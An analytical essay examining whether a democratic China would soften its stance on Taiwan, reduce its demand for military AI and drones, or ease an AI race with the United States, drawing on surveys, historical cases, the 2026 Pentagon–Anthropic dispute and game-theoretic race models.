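Chinese survey respondents may hide dovish opinions on Taiwan. Truex, a political scientist at Princeton, describes two reasons for doubting Chinese surveys. Some respondents may fear that officials can see their answers. Others may treat a survey like a school exam and look for the correct answer, as the economist Yasheng Huang has warned. Liu and Li also found that people were more likely to take a hard line if their friends and relatives did.

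Censorship could hide hawkish opinions too. The CCP says that it prefers peaceful unification but reserves the right to use force, so the safe answer to a pollster is to be warm towards the Taiwanese and tough on independence. Someone who tells a pollster that China should invade at once is implying that Xi has been too patient. The answers in the China Pulse polls closely match official messages, as Nick Zeller, one of the researchers, has said. That could be because the party has persuaded people or because they are giving the answer they think is safe.

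Researchers use list experiments to estimate how many people hold an opinion without learning who they are. They divide respondents at random into two groups. One group sees three harmless statements, such as one about liking sport, and the other sees the same three plus a sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with. In an invented example, the first group agrees with 1.4 statements on average and the second with 2.0. The difference of 0.6 implies that 60% of people agree with the sensitive statement.

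This method protects people unless they agree with everything or nothing on the list, so researchers choose harmless statements that few people would either accept or reject in full. The protection makes the results less precise. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error might be about seven percentage points, compared with about two points for a direct question to all 2,000.

Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used list experiments in two online surveys in 2020. Truex reports that about 95% of people said they supported Xi when asked directly, but the list experiment put his support at 65% to 70%. Only 8% of those who would not protest against the government gave fear of the consequences as their reason when asked directly. The list experiment suggested that fear kept nearly 40% of all respondents from protesting. Other researchers have found much smaller gaps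 between direct answers and list experiment results, or none, and all these samples have weaknesses.

These experiments measured support for the leadership, so it would be wrong to subtract 25 or 30 points from support for war over Taiwan. But if even one in ten of the people who accepted a full-scale war in Liu and Li's survey were only giving the expected answer, true support would be 49.5%, just short of a majority.

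Even if people answered a poll honestly, it would record opinions formed under news censorship. A free press might make those opinions more moderate, but it could equally harden them by publishing insults from Taiwanese politicians and videos of confrontations at sea.

### The case that democracy would ease the dispute

Michael Breen argues in a Korea Times opinion column, *Will China become a liberal democracy?*, that a democratic China would be less likely to threaten Taiwan and would compete with its neighbours much as France and Germany do. He does not explain in detail how this would happen, but there are three plausible ways.

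Taiwan might trust a democratic government enough to negotiate with it. Its leaders have little reason to believe a CCP promise of self-rule, because Beijing promised Hong Kong fifty years of autonomy in 1997 and then imposed a harsh national security law there in 2020. Independent courts and an opposition in Beijing would make a similar promise more credible. In 1991 Taiwan's government adopted guidelines that made unification with a free and democratic China its official goal.

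Taiwan's government set the guidelines aside in 2006, and the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Shared Confidence, Diverging Expectations in the Taiwan Strait* reports that only 4% of Taiwanese want to move closer to unification if it would damage relations with the United States. Some might be more willing if China were a democracy, but 4% is a very low starting point. A democratic China would probably have to settle for something short of unification, such as a long truce or a loose association, but most of Liu and Li's respondents rejected permanent separation.

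Winning votes would also give elected leaders a source of legitimacy besides nationalism. This would help most if Xi needed the dispute over Taiwan to stay in power. Truex doubts that he does, and is unconvinced that Xi would start a war to distract an unhappy public. He thinks Xi's personal ambitions would be the main reason for an invasion. If that is right, replacing Xi with a less ambitious leader could matter more than holding elections.

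The third way is through open debate about the costs of war, which Pei expected to strengthen moderates. Elections would also give more influence to poorer people, who seem to be less hawkish. In the winter survey by Zeller and colleagues, 54% of the lowest earners opposed force in all circumstances, compared with a quarter of the highest earners. Both groups were small, but the pattern held across the larger groups between them. The CCP now hears most easily from officials, business people and internet users, while an elected government would also need the votes of farmers and factory workers.

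### The case that democracy would harden it

Parties competing for votes might each try to take a harder line on Taiwan than their rivals, especially during a transition. Opponents could easily attack a party that offered Taiwan real autonomy, and a leader who gave up the claim altogether might lose office. The CCP can censor complaints about an unpopular concession, but an elected government would largely lose that power.

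Chinese voters would also still be influenced by what they learned at school. According to the Paulson Institute, Johnston dates any rise in nationalism to around the early 1990s, when the CCP began its Patriotic Education Campaign. The campaign taught children about foreign invasions and the party's role in ending them. People who started school then are now in their late thirties and early forties, and they would be voting for decades after party rule ended.

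The reasons people give for wanting Taiwan reflect this education. In the winter survey, 80% said that unification would settle a problem left over from history and 71% mentioned a shared culture. Only 45% thought Taiwan's semiconductor industry was important. An elected government would therefore face little public demand for a war to control the factories that make advanced AI chips. But a deal over chips would not satisfy voters either, because most of them want unification for reasons of history and culture.

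Nationalism in China is older than the CCP and has often gone together with calls for democracy. In 1919, students in Beijing protested the Paris peace conference's decision to give Germany's rights in Shandong province to Japan. The movement they started demanded both democracy and a government that would stand up to foreign powers.

Even so, nationalist voters can accept compromises. The Economist reports that almost half of China Pulse respondents would give up some claims in the South China Sea if the United States reduced its military presence in Asia. The CCP calls those claims indisputable, so official teaching evidently does not determine opinion on every territorial question. Most people care much more about Taiwan than about the South China Sea, but the result suggests that their willingness to compromise may depend partly on what China gets in return.

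### How elected governments have handled territorial claims

India and Pakistan are the most discouraging comparison. Both have held competitive elections for much of their history, but they have not settled their dispute over Kashmir. In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police there. India responded by bombing a site inside Pakistan, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi's party won a larger majority that spring. In May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir, the two countries fought for four days with missiles, drones and aircraft.

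India and Pakistan held their most promising negotiations over Kashmir between 2004 and 2007, when Pervez Musharraf, a general who had seized power in a coup, ruled Pakistan. Secret envoys from Musharraf and India's elected prime minister, Manmohan Singh, worked on a plan for self-government and open movement across the line dividing the region. The talks faded as Musharraf's hold on power weakened. A dictator may find it easier than an elected leader to offer concessions, but may have more trouble making them last.

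Pakistan's elected governments have had doubtful control over their army, as in the 1999 Kargil war. Kashmir is therefore a better guide to how a new Chinese democracy might act over Taiwan if the PLA kept its political power than to how an established Chinese democracy might act.

Voters can also choose compromise, as they did in Argentina. The country's military rulers nearly went to war with Chile in 1978 over three small islands near Cape Horn. After democracy returned, President Raúl Alfonsín held a referendum in 1984 on a treaty that left the islands to Chile, and about four in five voters approved it. Argentina still claims the Falkland Islands and has written the claim into its constitution, but none of its elected governments has gone to war over them.

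Irish voters went further in 1998, when 94% agreed, as part of a peace agreement, to replace the claim to Northern Ireland in their 1937 constitution with a hope for unity by consent. Taiwan did something similar during its own transition to democracy, when President Lee Teng-hui formally ended the state of war with the Chinese communists in 1991 and gave up the aim of retaking the mainland by force.

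Ireland and Taiwan had little to lose by renouncing force, since neither could have defeated its much stronger neighbour. China is far stronger than Taiwan, so India's seizure of Goa may be a closer parallel. Portugal, then a dictatorship, ruled Goa, a small territory on India's west coast, and refused for years to discuss leaving. In December 1961 Jawaharlal Nehru's elected government sent in the army and took Goa in less than two days. The operation was popular, and Nehru's party won a national election two months later.

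Goa had no elected government and no ally willing to fight for it, so India could expect a quick victory with few losses. Attacking Taiwan would be much riskier. These cases suggest that an elected Chinese government would probably keep the claim for decades, and that whether it used force would depend heavily on the losses it expected.

### What voters want and what they would pay for

A voter can want unification and still oppose a war to achieve it. In the winter survey, 50% of respondents agreed that force would only make the Taiwan problem worse, and 24% disagreed. Lee (2023), in *Solving the Taiwan Issue*, lists the beliefs associated with lower support for coercion in Liu and Li's study. The association was strongest for expecting high economic costs, followed by heavy casualties, Taiwanese resistance, American intervention and damage to China's reputation. These correlations don't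 show that the beliefs reduce support for coercion, since people who already dislike war may be quicker to believe that it would go badly.

*Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War* (Aksoy, Enamorado and Yang, 2024) describes an experiment in which Chinese respondents read extracts from real state news reports in June 2022 and June 2023. One group read about a festival and another about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Reading about the invasion raised support for using force against Taiwan by about eight percentage points in both years. Most of the increase disappeared when people also read about Western military help for Ukraine. News about economic sanctions had less effect.

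The invasion report seems to have raised support partly by making people more confident that China would win. Beliefs about the military and economic losses from a war explained less than 5% of the effect. Aksoy and colleagues conclude that respondents cared more about the chance of victory than about the losses. However, the report barely changed the losses people expected, so the experiment shows little about how they would react if those expectations fell substantially.

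Cheap uncrewed forces might make an invasion more acceptable to voters by reducing Chinese casualties. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 25 in every 100 voters would support an invasion whatever the losses, 30 would oppose it whatever the losses, and 45 would support it only if few Chinese soldiers were likely to die. A government expecting heavy casualties could count on 25 voters, but that would rise to 70 if it could convince people that drones and uncrewed ships would do most of the fighting.

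Even a war fought with drones would close shipping lanes and bring sanctions, and Liu and Li's respondents seemed to worry most about economic damage. Taiwan would have drones too. IGCC's *Does Taiwan Have the Will to Defend Itself?* describes a January 2026 survey in which more than half of Taiwanese respondents said they were moderately or very willing to resist a Chinese attack at all cost, and the share did not fall if the United States stayed out.

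The gap between what people want and the sacrifices they would accept is smallest for small operations. Most respondents already support attacking Kinmen and Matsu if Taiwan declares independence, and a majority support a blockade. Drones could make either operation look almost free of casualties. The American law that commits Washington to help Taiwan defend itself does not cover the two island groups, so an elected Chinese government might expect the United States to stay out. Taiwan would probably fight back, and American ships might then move closer to protect the main island. A limited attack that voters had supported could then grow into the larger war that most of them had opposed.

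## How the form of government changes the demand for military AI

Chinese voters who would oppose an invasion of Taiwan might accept a smaller operation in which drones did most of the fighting. An elected government would have that reason to build drones, but one-party rule creates other reasons to build them. Democratisation would strengthen some of China's incentives to acquire military AI and weaken others, while the pressure from American weapons would hardly change.

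### Sparing soldiers

Leaders who can lose an election over dead soldiers have a reason to replace soldiers with machines. Erik Gartzke asked in *Democracy and the Preparation for War* (2001) whether the form of government affects how states plan for casualties. If it does, democracies should spend more on equipment and less on troops than autocracies do. This effect is hard to separate from the effect of wealth, because most democracies are rich, and rich countries also replace people with machines in factories and on farms. Holding elections would not suddenly make China richer, so only the political effect matters here.

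Jonathan Caverley argued in *Democratic Militarism* (2014) that a well-equipped military lets most voters pass the burden of war to someone else, because the rich pay most of the taxes while machines and a small professional force do most of the fighting. A typical voter gives up little, and so may support more weapons and more wars than are good for the country as a whole. Suppose a drone fleet costs 500 points and gives each of five households 70 points of security, a total benefit of only 350 points. If the richest household pays 300 points in tax and the others pay 50 each, four of the five still gain from the fleet and vote for it.

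This argument fits China only partly. China has a wide gap between rich and poor, but its government raises much of its money from taxes on goods and services, which poor people pay too. The present government also has reasons to avoid casualties. Under the one-child policy, which lasted until 2015, millions of couples had only one child, so a soldier's death may leave his parents with none. The long official silence after the 2020 border clash with India suggests the CCP worries about how the public reacts to losses. Democracy would therefore strengthen an incentive that already exists.

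Elected leaders may also be readier to fight when their own troops face less danger. The political scientist Michael Horowitz thinks drones make democracies in particular more likely to attack suspected militants, because no pilot can die (quoted in Penn Today, *Penn Researcher Illustrates Impact of Drone Usage in Areas of Conflict*). In 2011 the Obama administration argued that a law limiting military operations without Congress's approval to 60 days did not cover the bombing of Libya, partly because American forces faced so little danger. The low risk to American troops weakened a legal check on war as well as a political one. In a later interview, Obama worried that drones would let a president wage covert wars around the world with no democratic debate (quoted in Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2016, *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think*).

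On the other hand, a government that loses a drone is under less pressure to retaliate. Majalla's *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, a reprint of an article by Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2020), describes experimental war games in which military decision-makers favoured a more aggressive response to the loss of a crewed aircraft than of a drone. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone worth $130 million in June 2019, President Trump called off air strikes, saying they would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

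Whether drones reduce the overall danger depends on how many more missions governments order when they can use them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government orders two crewed missions a year near Taiwan, each with a 2% chance of starting a wider war. If drones halved that chance but the government ordered six drone missions a year instead, the yearly risk would rise from about 4% to about 6%.

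### Forces that cannot disobey

Rulers who fear a coup often weaken their own armies on purpose. Caitlin Talmadge described in *The Dictator's Army* (2015) how these rulers promote officers for loyalty over skill, restrict realistic training and make commanders wait for orders from the top. Saddam Hussein's army fought badly under these practices early in the Iran-Iraq War. When he later relaxed them for some units, those units fought much better. Military AI seems to offer such rulers a way to have capable forces without trusting capable officers.

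Robert Work, then the American deputy secretary of defence, predicted in 2015 that authoritarian governments which see people as the weak link would "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions". Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann add that a few trusted people can supervise drones from one central place, so a ruler has far fewer soldiers to persuade. They were thinking mainly of repression at home, but needing fewer soldiers would also help a ruler who doubted that his officers would carry out an attack on Taiwan.

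A ruler who fears disobedience may be just as afraid of a weapon that acts out of his sight. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how Soviet designers considered a system that would launch nuclear missiles automatically if an attack killed the country's leaders. Soviet leaders adopted a version, called Perimeter, that left the final step to a few officers in a bunker. President Eisenhower had addressed the same problem by giving some American commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach Washington. These two cases fit the idea that autocrats prefer automation to sharing power with officers but stop short of removing people altogether, though they prove little about governments in general.

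A ruler who fears a coup would probably want drones that headquarters can watch and recall, and software that monitors his generals. He would have less use for weapons that choose their own targets after losing contact with headquarters. He would still need loyal engineers for any of these systems.

Democracy removes this incentive only once the army has accepted that elections decide who governs. In the first years after one-party rule, an elected president might face generals who owed their careers to the CCP and had more reason to overthrow him than they had to overthrow Xi. So he might want obedient machines even more than Xi does.

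### Which states acquired armed drones

Nobody has yet measured how the form of government affects the spread of military AI, so the closest evidence comes from armed drones. Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017), in *Droning On*, built the first systematic dataset on which countries sought and obtained drones. Countries with territorial disputes or a terrorist threat were more likely to seek them. Both democracies and autocracies were more likely than mixed regimes to develop armed drones, which suggests that voters' dislike of casualties and rulers' fear of disloyal troops can each create demand for them. Technological capacity strongly predicted which countries succeeded in obtaining the most sophisticated drones.

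In *Who's prone to drone?*, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) studied the spread of armed drones from 1994 to 2019. They found that the form of government had no significant effect until 2010, but that between 2011 and 2019 non-democracies became significantly more likely than democracies to pursue and obtain armed drones. States that wanted higher international status were also more likely to pursue them.

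The change came from the supply of drones. Before 2011 only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones. Eighteen more countries had obtained them by 2019, according to the article that Majalla reprinted, and 11 of those bought from China. Nine of the 11 were not democracies when they first acquired the drones. The United States sold armed drones only to France in those years, largely because it applied a 1987 agreement on missile exports to large drones. China was not a formal member of that agreement and put fewer conditions on how buyers used its weapons.

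Over those nine years, non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reported that non-democracies were also over four times as likely to pursue them. Many democracies may have wanted drones but could not find a seller, which would explain the gap between the two figures.

This imbalance may already be fading. Drone Wars UK's *Proliferation of armed drones continues apace resulting in numerous civilian casualties* counts more than forty states with large armed drones, 22 of which have acquired them since the start of 2021. The group's *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025) reports that China's exports of large drones fell as Turkey took over the market. It also reports that the Netherlands, Spain and Italy armed their US-supplied drones, so democracies evidently had no lasting objection to the technology.

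Drones are an imperfect stand-in for AI. Crews on the ground flew most of the drones in these studies and chose the targets, so buying one did not mean handing a decision to a machine. Large drones are also visible, and sellers can refuse to export them, while a government can adapt commercial AI software in secret. Older drones are slow and easy for modern air defences to shoot down, so they are more useful against insurgents than in a war between China and the United States. This might not be true of swarms or faster aircraft.

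The comparison is also weaker for China itself, because the rise after 2010 came from what other governments could buy from China. It is little evidence of what China's leaders would choose to build, and a democratic China would already have the factories and engineers. The finding that territorial disputes encouraged states to seek drones is more useful for forecasting, since an elected government in Beijing would inherit all of China's disputes.

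### AI and the party's control of the army

Chinese military writers often describe AI as a remedy for weak commanders. The PLA has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. Since about 2015, its official publications have carried complaints that some officers cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Software that sorts intelligence and suggests a plan could help with most of these tasks.

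Elsa Kania reported in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), written for the Center for a New American Security, that the AI program AlphaGo's 2016 victory over a champion Go player had strongly impressed Chinese strategists. Some of them expected that combat would eventually move too fast for people to direct. The Chinese government made a milder version of this idea official policy in its 2019 defence white paper, which described "intelligent" warfare as on the horizon.

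The CCP's insistence on commanding the army limits how far the PLA can follow these ideas. Party committees in the PLA make important decisions together, and a political officer shares authority with the commander of each larger unit. An AI system that produces a new plan every few seconds leaves committee members and officers little time to confer. If officers accept its advice without discussion, the party loses some control to whoever designed the system.

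The South China Morning Post reported in 2024 that researchers at a PLA college had built an AI to play the supreme commander in simulated wars, partly because senior commanders were seldom available for the exercises. The AI stayed in the laboratory, and the newspaper noted that only the Central Military Commission has the authority to command the PLA. A 2025 commentary in the PLA Daily, the army's own newspaper, argued that people should make the decisions and AI should help carry them out.

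Other Chinese specialists have more practical doubts. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed articles by Chinese defence experts and found that many thought the PLA lacked good enough data, sensors and networks. Some also worried that unreliable AI could cause a conflict to escalate. Journal articles are weak evidence of what the PLA will do, because the experts have reason to echo official themes and the PLA's war plans are secret. Still, the articles show that one-party rule does not automatically produce enthusiasm for autonomous weapons.

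Democratisation would not make PLA officers better at their jobs, so the demand for software to advise them would continue for years. It could even grow if a new government dismissed experienced officers for their loyalty to the party. Democracy would also remove the party committees, and with them one reason to keep decisions at the top. A professional national army would probably give its commanders more freedom, and they might give more freedom to machines, which could make autonomous weapons more likely.

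### Public opinion, law and the press

Polls do not suggest that Chinese people are much keener on autonomous weapons than people in democracies. Around the start of 2021, Ipsos asked people in more than two dozen countries about such weapons for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban. Similar, modest majorities opposed them in China and the United States. In China, Ipsos reached mainly urban and educated internet users, and respondents may have known that their government had expressed support for some kind of ban. Chinese opposition could therefore be stronger or weaker than American opposition, but the poll gives no evidence of a large difference.

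Opposition to autonomous weapons in democracies also depends on the circumstances. In an American survey experiment, *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), Horowitz found that people became more willing to accept these weapons when told that other countries were developing them. A Chinese government that wanted public support for such weapons could build it by accurately describing the American programmes.

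Democracy mainly changes what people can do if they object to military AI. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on drone footage for the Pentagon's Project Maven. Journalists reported the dispute freely, and Google let the contract lapse. Workers at a Chinese technology company could not organise such a campaign in public against the PLA. But the protest did not stop Maven, because other companies took over the work. In 2025 Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons.

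Companies' rules for their own products also depend on users' cooperation. According to Reuters, researchers linked to the PLA built ChatBIT from a model that the American company Meta had published for anyone to download. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company could not enforce them against researchers in China.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

The United States is the best available test of democratic restraint on military AI, because it has independent courts, a free press and some of the strongest AI companies. A Pentagon directive requires commanders and operators to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but it does not ban autonomous weapons.

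In 2026 the Pentagon and Dario Amodei's company, Anthropic, clashed openly over those rules. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the military used its models.

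In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that existing law did not anticipate how much AI could do with information about Americans. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred.

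Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose the military to spying or sabotage. He also warned that he might invoke a law that lets the government compel companies to supply essential goods. He was threatening to treat the company as both a danger to national security and indispensable. Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing business with the company.

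The government's case is partly an argument about democracy. Todd Blanche of the Justice Department, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, said that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, not to a technology company. Americans had elected Trump, not Amodei. A general would also have a real problem if a contract dispute could take away a vital system in the middle of a war. The best answer is that in a democracy Congress should set the limits, but it had not done so.

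Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation before hearing the full case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges were reluctant to manage the Pentagon's choice of AI suppliers during an active conflict. Retired senior officers, former heads of the armed services, and employees of rivals OpenAI and Google filed arguments supporting Anthropic.

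In August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Lin also noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic right after blacklisting it, and was still discussing work on the company's newer Mythos model. These talks are hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, and they show how much the Pentagon wanted the technology.

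The appeals court, however, upheld the Pentagon's other designation on September 25 by two votes to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority held that the Pentagon had enough evidence to conclude that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

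In October, Anthropic asked all the appeals court's judges to reconsider the ruling (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The request was still pending on November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant it, because the court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the appeals court's ruling stands, and so does Lin's ruling against the parallel designation.

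American institutions gave Anthropic protections that a Chinese company would lack. It could refuse the defence secretary, publish its reasons, sue the government and win in at least one court. But Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that many others had never raised its concerns. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not stop the military from building autonomous weapons with another company's AI.

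Congress could stop the Pentagon's adoption of military AI, but it has moved more slowly. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in the summer, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In October, senators from both parties proposed new reporting requirements for large AI contractors, along with guidance that *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes as voluntary. That month, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging lawmakers to add firm limits to the annual defence bill. A new Chinese parliament, with no experience of supervising an army, would probably take longer.

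### Pressure from a rival's weapons

Governments of every kind want military AI when their enemies have it. Of the weapons and command systems that Simmons-Edler and colleagues list, 14 were in service by 2024. Seven came from the United States, Israel, Ukraine and Estonia, and the other seven from Russia, Iran and Turkey. Wartime Ukraine and Turkey are hard to classify as democracies or autocracies, but most of these countries were at war or close to it, which seems to explain their choices better than their form of government does.

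SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* supports this reading. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, attributes the recent rise in production and exports of missiles and armed drones to current wars and to states refilling or expanding their arsenals. An elected Chinese government would face the same American drones across the Pacific and receive much the same advice from its generals.

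Uncertainty makes this pressure worse. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that governments may resist regulating their own weapons for fear of falling behind, and may even look for conflicts to test them in. A free press could reduce the uncertainty a little by exposing systems that don't work. But it could also increase demand for military AI by publicising American advances, and opposition parties could accuse the government of neglecting defence.

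Democracy might ease the pressure indirectly if Washington came to see China as less threatening and slowed its own programmes. That would take time, because military planners prepare for what another country's weapons can do as well as what its leaders intend. As long as the PLA kept its missiles and drones, American commanders would plan against them, and the PLA would have to respond to those plans.

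### What democratisation would change, and when

The directions and dates in this table are judgements. The evidence is strongest for the effect of a rival's weapons and weakest for the effect of coup fears on AI, which nobody has tested directly.

| Incentive | Effect of democracy on China's demand for military AI | When the change would come |
|---|---|---|
| Sparing soldiers | Raises it, above all for uncrewed weapons | Soon after competitive elections begin |
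| Fear of coups | Lowers it in the end | After years of secure civilian control, with a possible rise before that |
| Weak commanders | Little effect | As a new generation of officers gains experience |
| Party control of decisions | May raise it, by removing a limit on weapons that act alone | When the army stops answering to the party |
| Press and public opinion | Lowers it slightly and exposes failures | Within months, if censorship ends |
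| Courts and parliament | Lowers it modestly | After years, once they can see military plans and refuse money |
| A rival's weapons | Almost none | Only if the United States and China's neighbours change course |

The desire to spare soldiers would probably grow fastest, because politicians would worry about bereaved families as soon as they could vote and speak to reporters. The institutions that might limit AI weapons would take much longer to build. In its first years, a democratic China could easily want more drones than the present government does and have little control over how its generals used them.

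## Whether two democracies would still race for advanced AI

The race for advanced AI matters more than demand for any one weapon, because the winner might gain an edge in every kind of weapon. Americans may fear losing the race because of what the CCP would do with victory, or because they fear any country strong enough to dictate terms to them. Democratisation in China could remove the first fear but not the second.

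American companies and politicians appeal to both fears. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning to the US government about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google's submission referred only to a "global AI competition", a description that would still fit if the party fell. President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), doesn't mention China's form of government either. Such statements are weak evidence of motives, since companies that want lighter regulation will use whatever argument works. But they suggest that some of the pressure to race would outlast one-party rule.

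### How fear of a rival erodes safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by skipping precautions. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

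Suppose, with invented numbers, that China's project is completely safe. The American project has a 50% chance of winning if it is also completely safe, and a 70% chance if it cuts its safety to 90%.

- Caution is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − *e*) = 1 − 0.5*e*.
- Haste is worth 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × (1 − *e*) = 0.93 − 0.3*e*.

Haste is the better choice only when *e* is above 0.35. If *e* is 0.6 and half of that comes from fear of the CCP, democracy in China would lower it to 0.3, and the Americans would then do better to be careful.

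That assumes a careful rival. If China's project is also only 90% safe, a cautious American project has a 30% chance of winning and a hasty one has a 50% chance. Haste is then the better choice when *e* is above about 0.17. At 0.3, therefore, each side would make the same choice it expected the other to make. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call this a trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap*. They think the United States and China are already in one because superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work, is so dangerous. In the invented example, democracy would make it possible for trust to stop the race.

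Beijing's hostility matters as much as Washington's. Aaron Friedberg wrote in *Hegemony with Chinese Characteristics* (2011) that Chinese strategists had feared since the end of the Cold War that the United States wanted to bring down their government as it had the Soviet Union's. An elected government would have less reason to fear this, so it might find an American victory in the AI race easier to accept.

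When both teams in the model know each other's abilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by *e*, up to complete safety. With a lead of 0.3 and an *e* of 0.6, the leader is 50% safe. If democracy halved *e* but also helped China's laboratories halve the American lead, safety would stay at 50%. International Policy Digest's *A Democratic China and Russia Would be More of a Challenge* predicts a change of this kind, arguing that a democratic China would pursue its present aims with a more efficient economy and officers chosen for competence.

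Democracy might help China narrow the American lead in AI, but that lead may already be too small to narrow much. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, while China was under one-party rule.

A democratic China would probably be more open about its AI, and the effect of that openness on risk in the model is surprising. The table shows the chance of a disaster with two teams when skipping every precaution gives a team an advantage twice as large as the greatest possible difference in ability.

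| Enmity | Neither team knows anyone's ability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is safest, because a team that knows it is behind has a reason to take risks. But laboratories know something about their own abilities, so openness would realistically move them from the third column to the fourth. That change makes no difference when enmity is at its highest, and it makes the race safer when enmity is lower. When ability counts for much more than risk-taking, though, secrecy can be safer.

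The percentages depend on invented inputs and do not measure the real chance of a disaster. The disaster in the model is also an accident, not a war. However, a government that dreads a rival's victory has more reason both to cut corners on safety and to use force to prevent that victory.

### What could show that democracy lowers enmity

Nobody seems to have measured how much less Americans would mind losing the race to a democratic China. The closest evidence comes from the experiments by Tomz and Weeks, in which Americans and Britons found a country's nuclear programme less threatening if the country was a democracy.

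A better test would describe to respondents a country about to build superintelligence before the United States, and vary whether it was a democracy, whether it was an ally and how far ahead it was. Researchers could ask how much risk of disaster respondents would accept in an American project to avoid losing the race. Someone who finds a 30% risk of disaster exactly as bad as the rival's safe victory has an *e* of 0.3. Officials' answers would matter more than voters', since officials would decide how fast the American project moved.

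American rules on chip exports suggest that democracy helps a country win American trust, but that alliances and business deals can matter more. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that let 18 allies and partners, all democracies, buy advanced AI chips almost freely, but limited sales to most other countries, including democracies such as India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply, and announced plans to supply large numbers of chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are monarchies. A democratic China would have no alliance with the United States and would be a far stronger competitor than India.

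### When a shift in power leads to war

Lower enmity would not by itself rule out a preventive war, because the commitment problem would remain. Fearon pointed out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that a weakening state may attack even if it does not expect to be attacked later, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger.

Fearon gives the example of Germany's fear of Russia in 1914. A stronger Russia might never have attacked Germany or Austria-Hungary, but it would have pushed harder in the Balkans, where its interests clashed with Austria's. Russia could have promised to hold back, but once it was strong, Austria would have had to give way, and that would have drawn Russia into breaking the promise whatever its wider aims.

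Robert Powell (2006) worked out how large the shift in power must be. Let *d* be the share of the disputed value that fighting would destroy, and let the shift be the rise in the stronger state's chance of winning. If both states care a great deal about the future, the weakening state will attack when

shift × (1 − *d*) > *d*.

Suppose two states dispute something that yields 100 points a year, and a war would destroy a fifth of its value. Each state has an even chance of winning now, but one is about to weaken. It can expect 40 points a year from fighting now, which is half of the remaining 80. If its rival's chance of winning is about to rise to 80%, the rival could expect 64 points from fighting later, so it would then accept only a peace deal that leaves the weakening state 36 or less. The weakening state does better by attacking now. If the rival's chance were going to rise only to 70%,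 a deal could leave the weakening state 44 points, and it would prefer peace.

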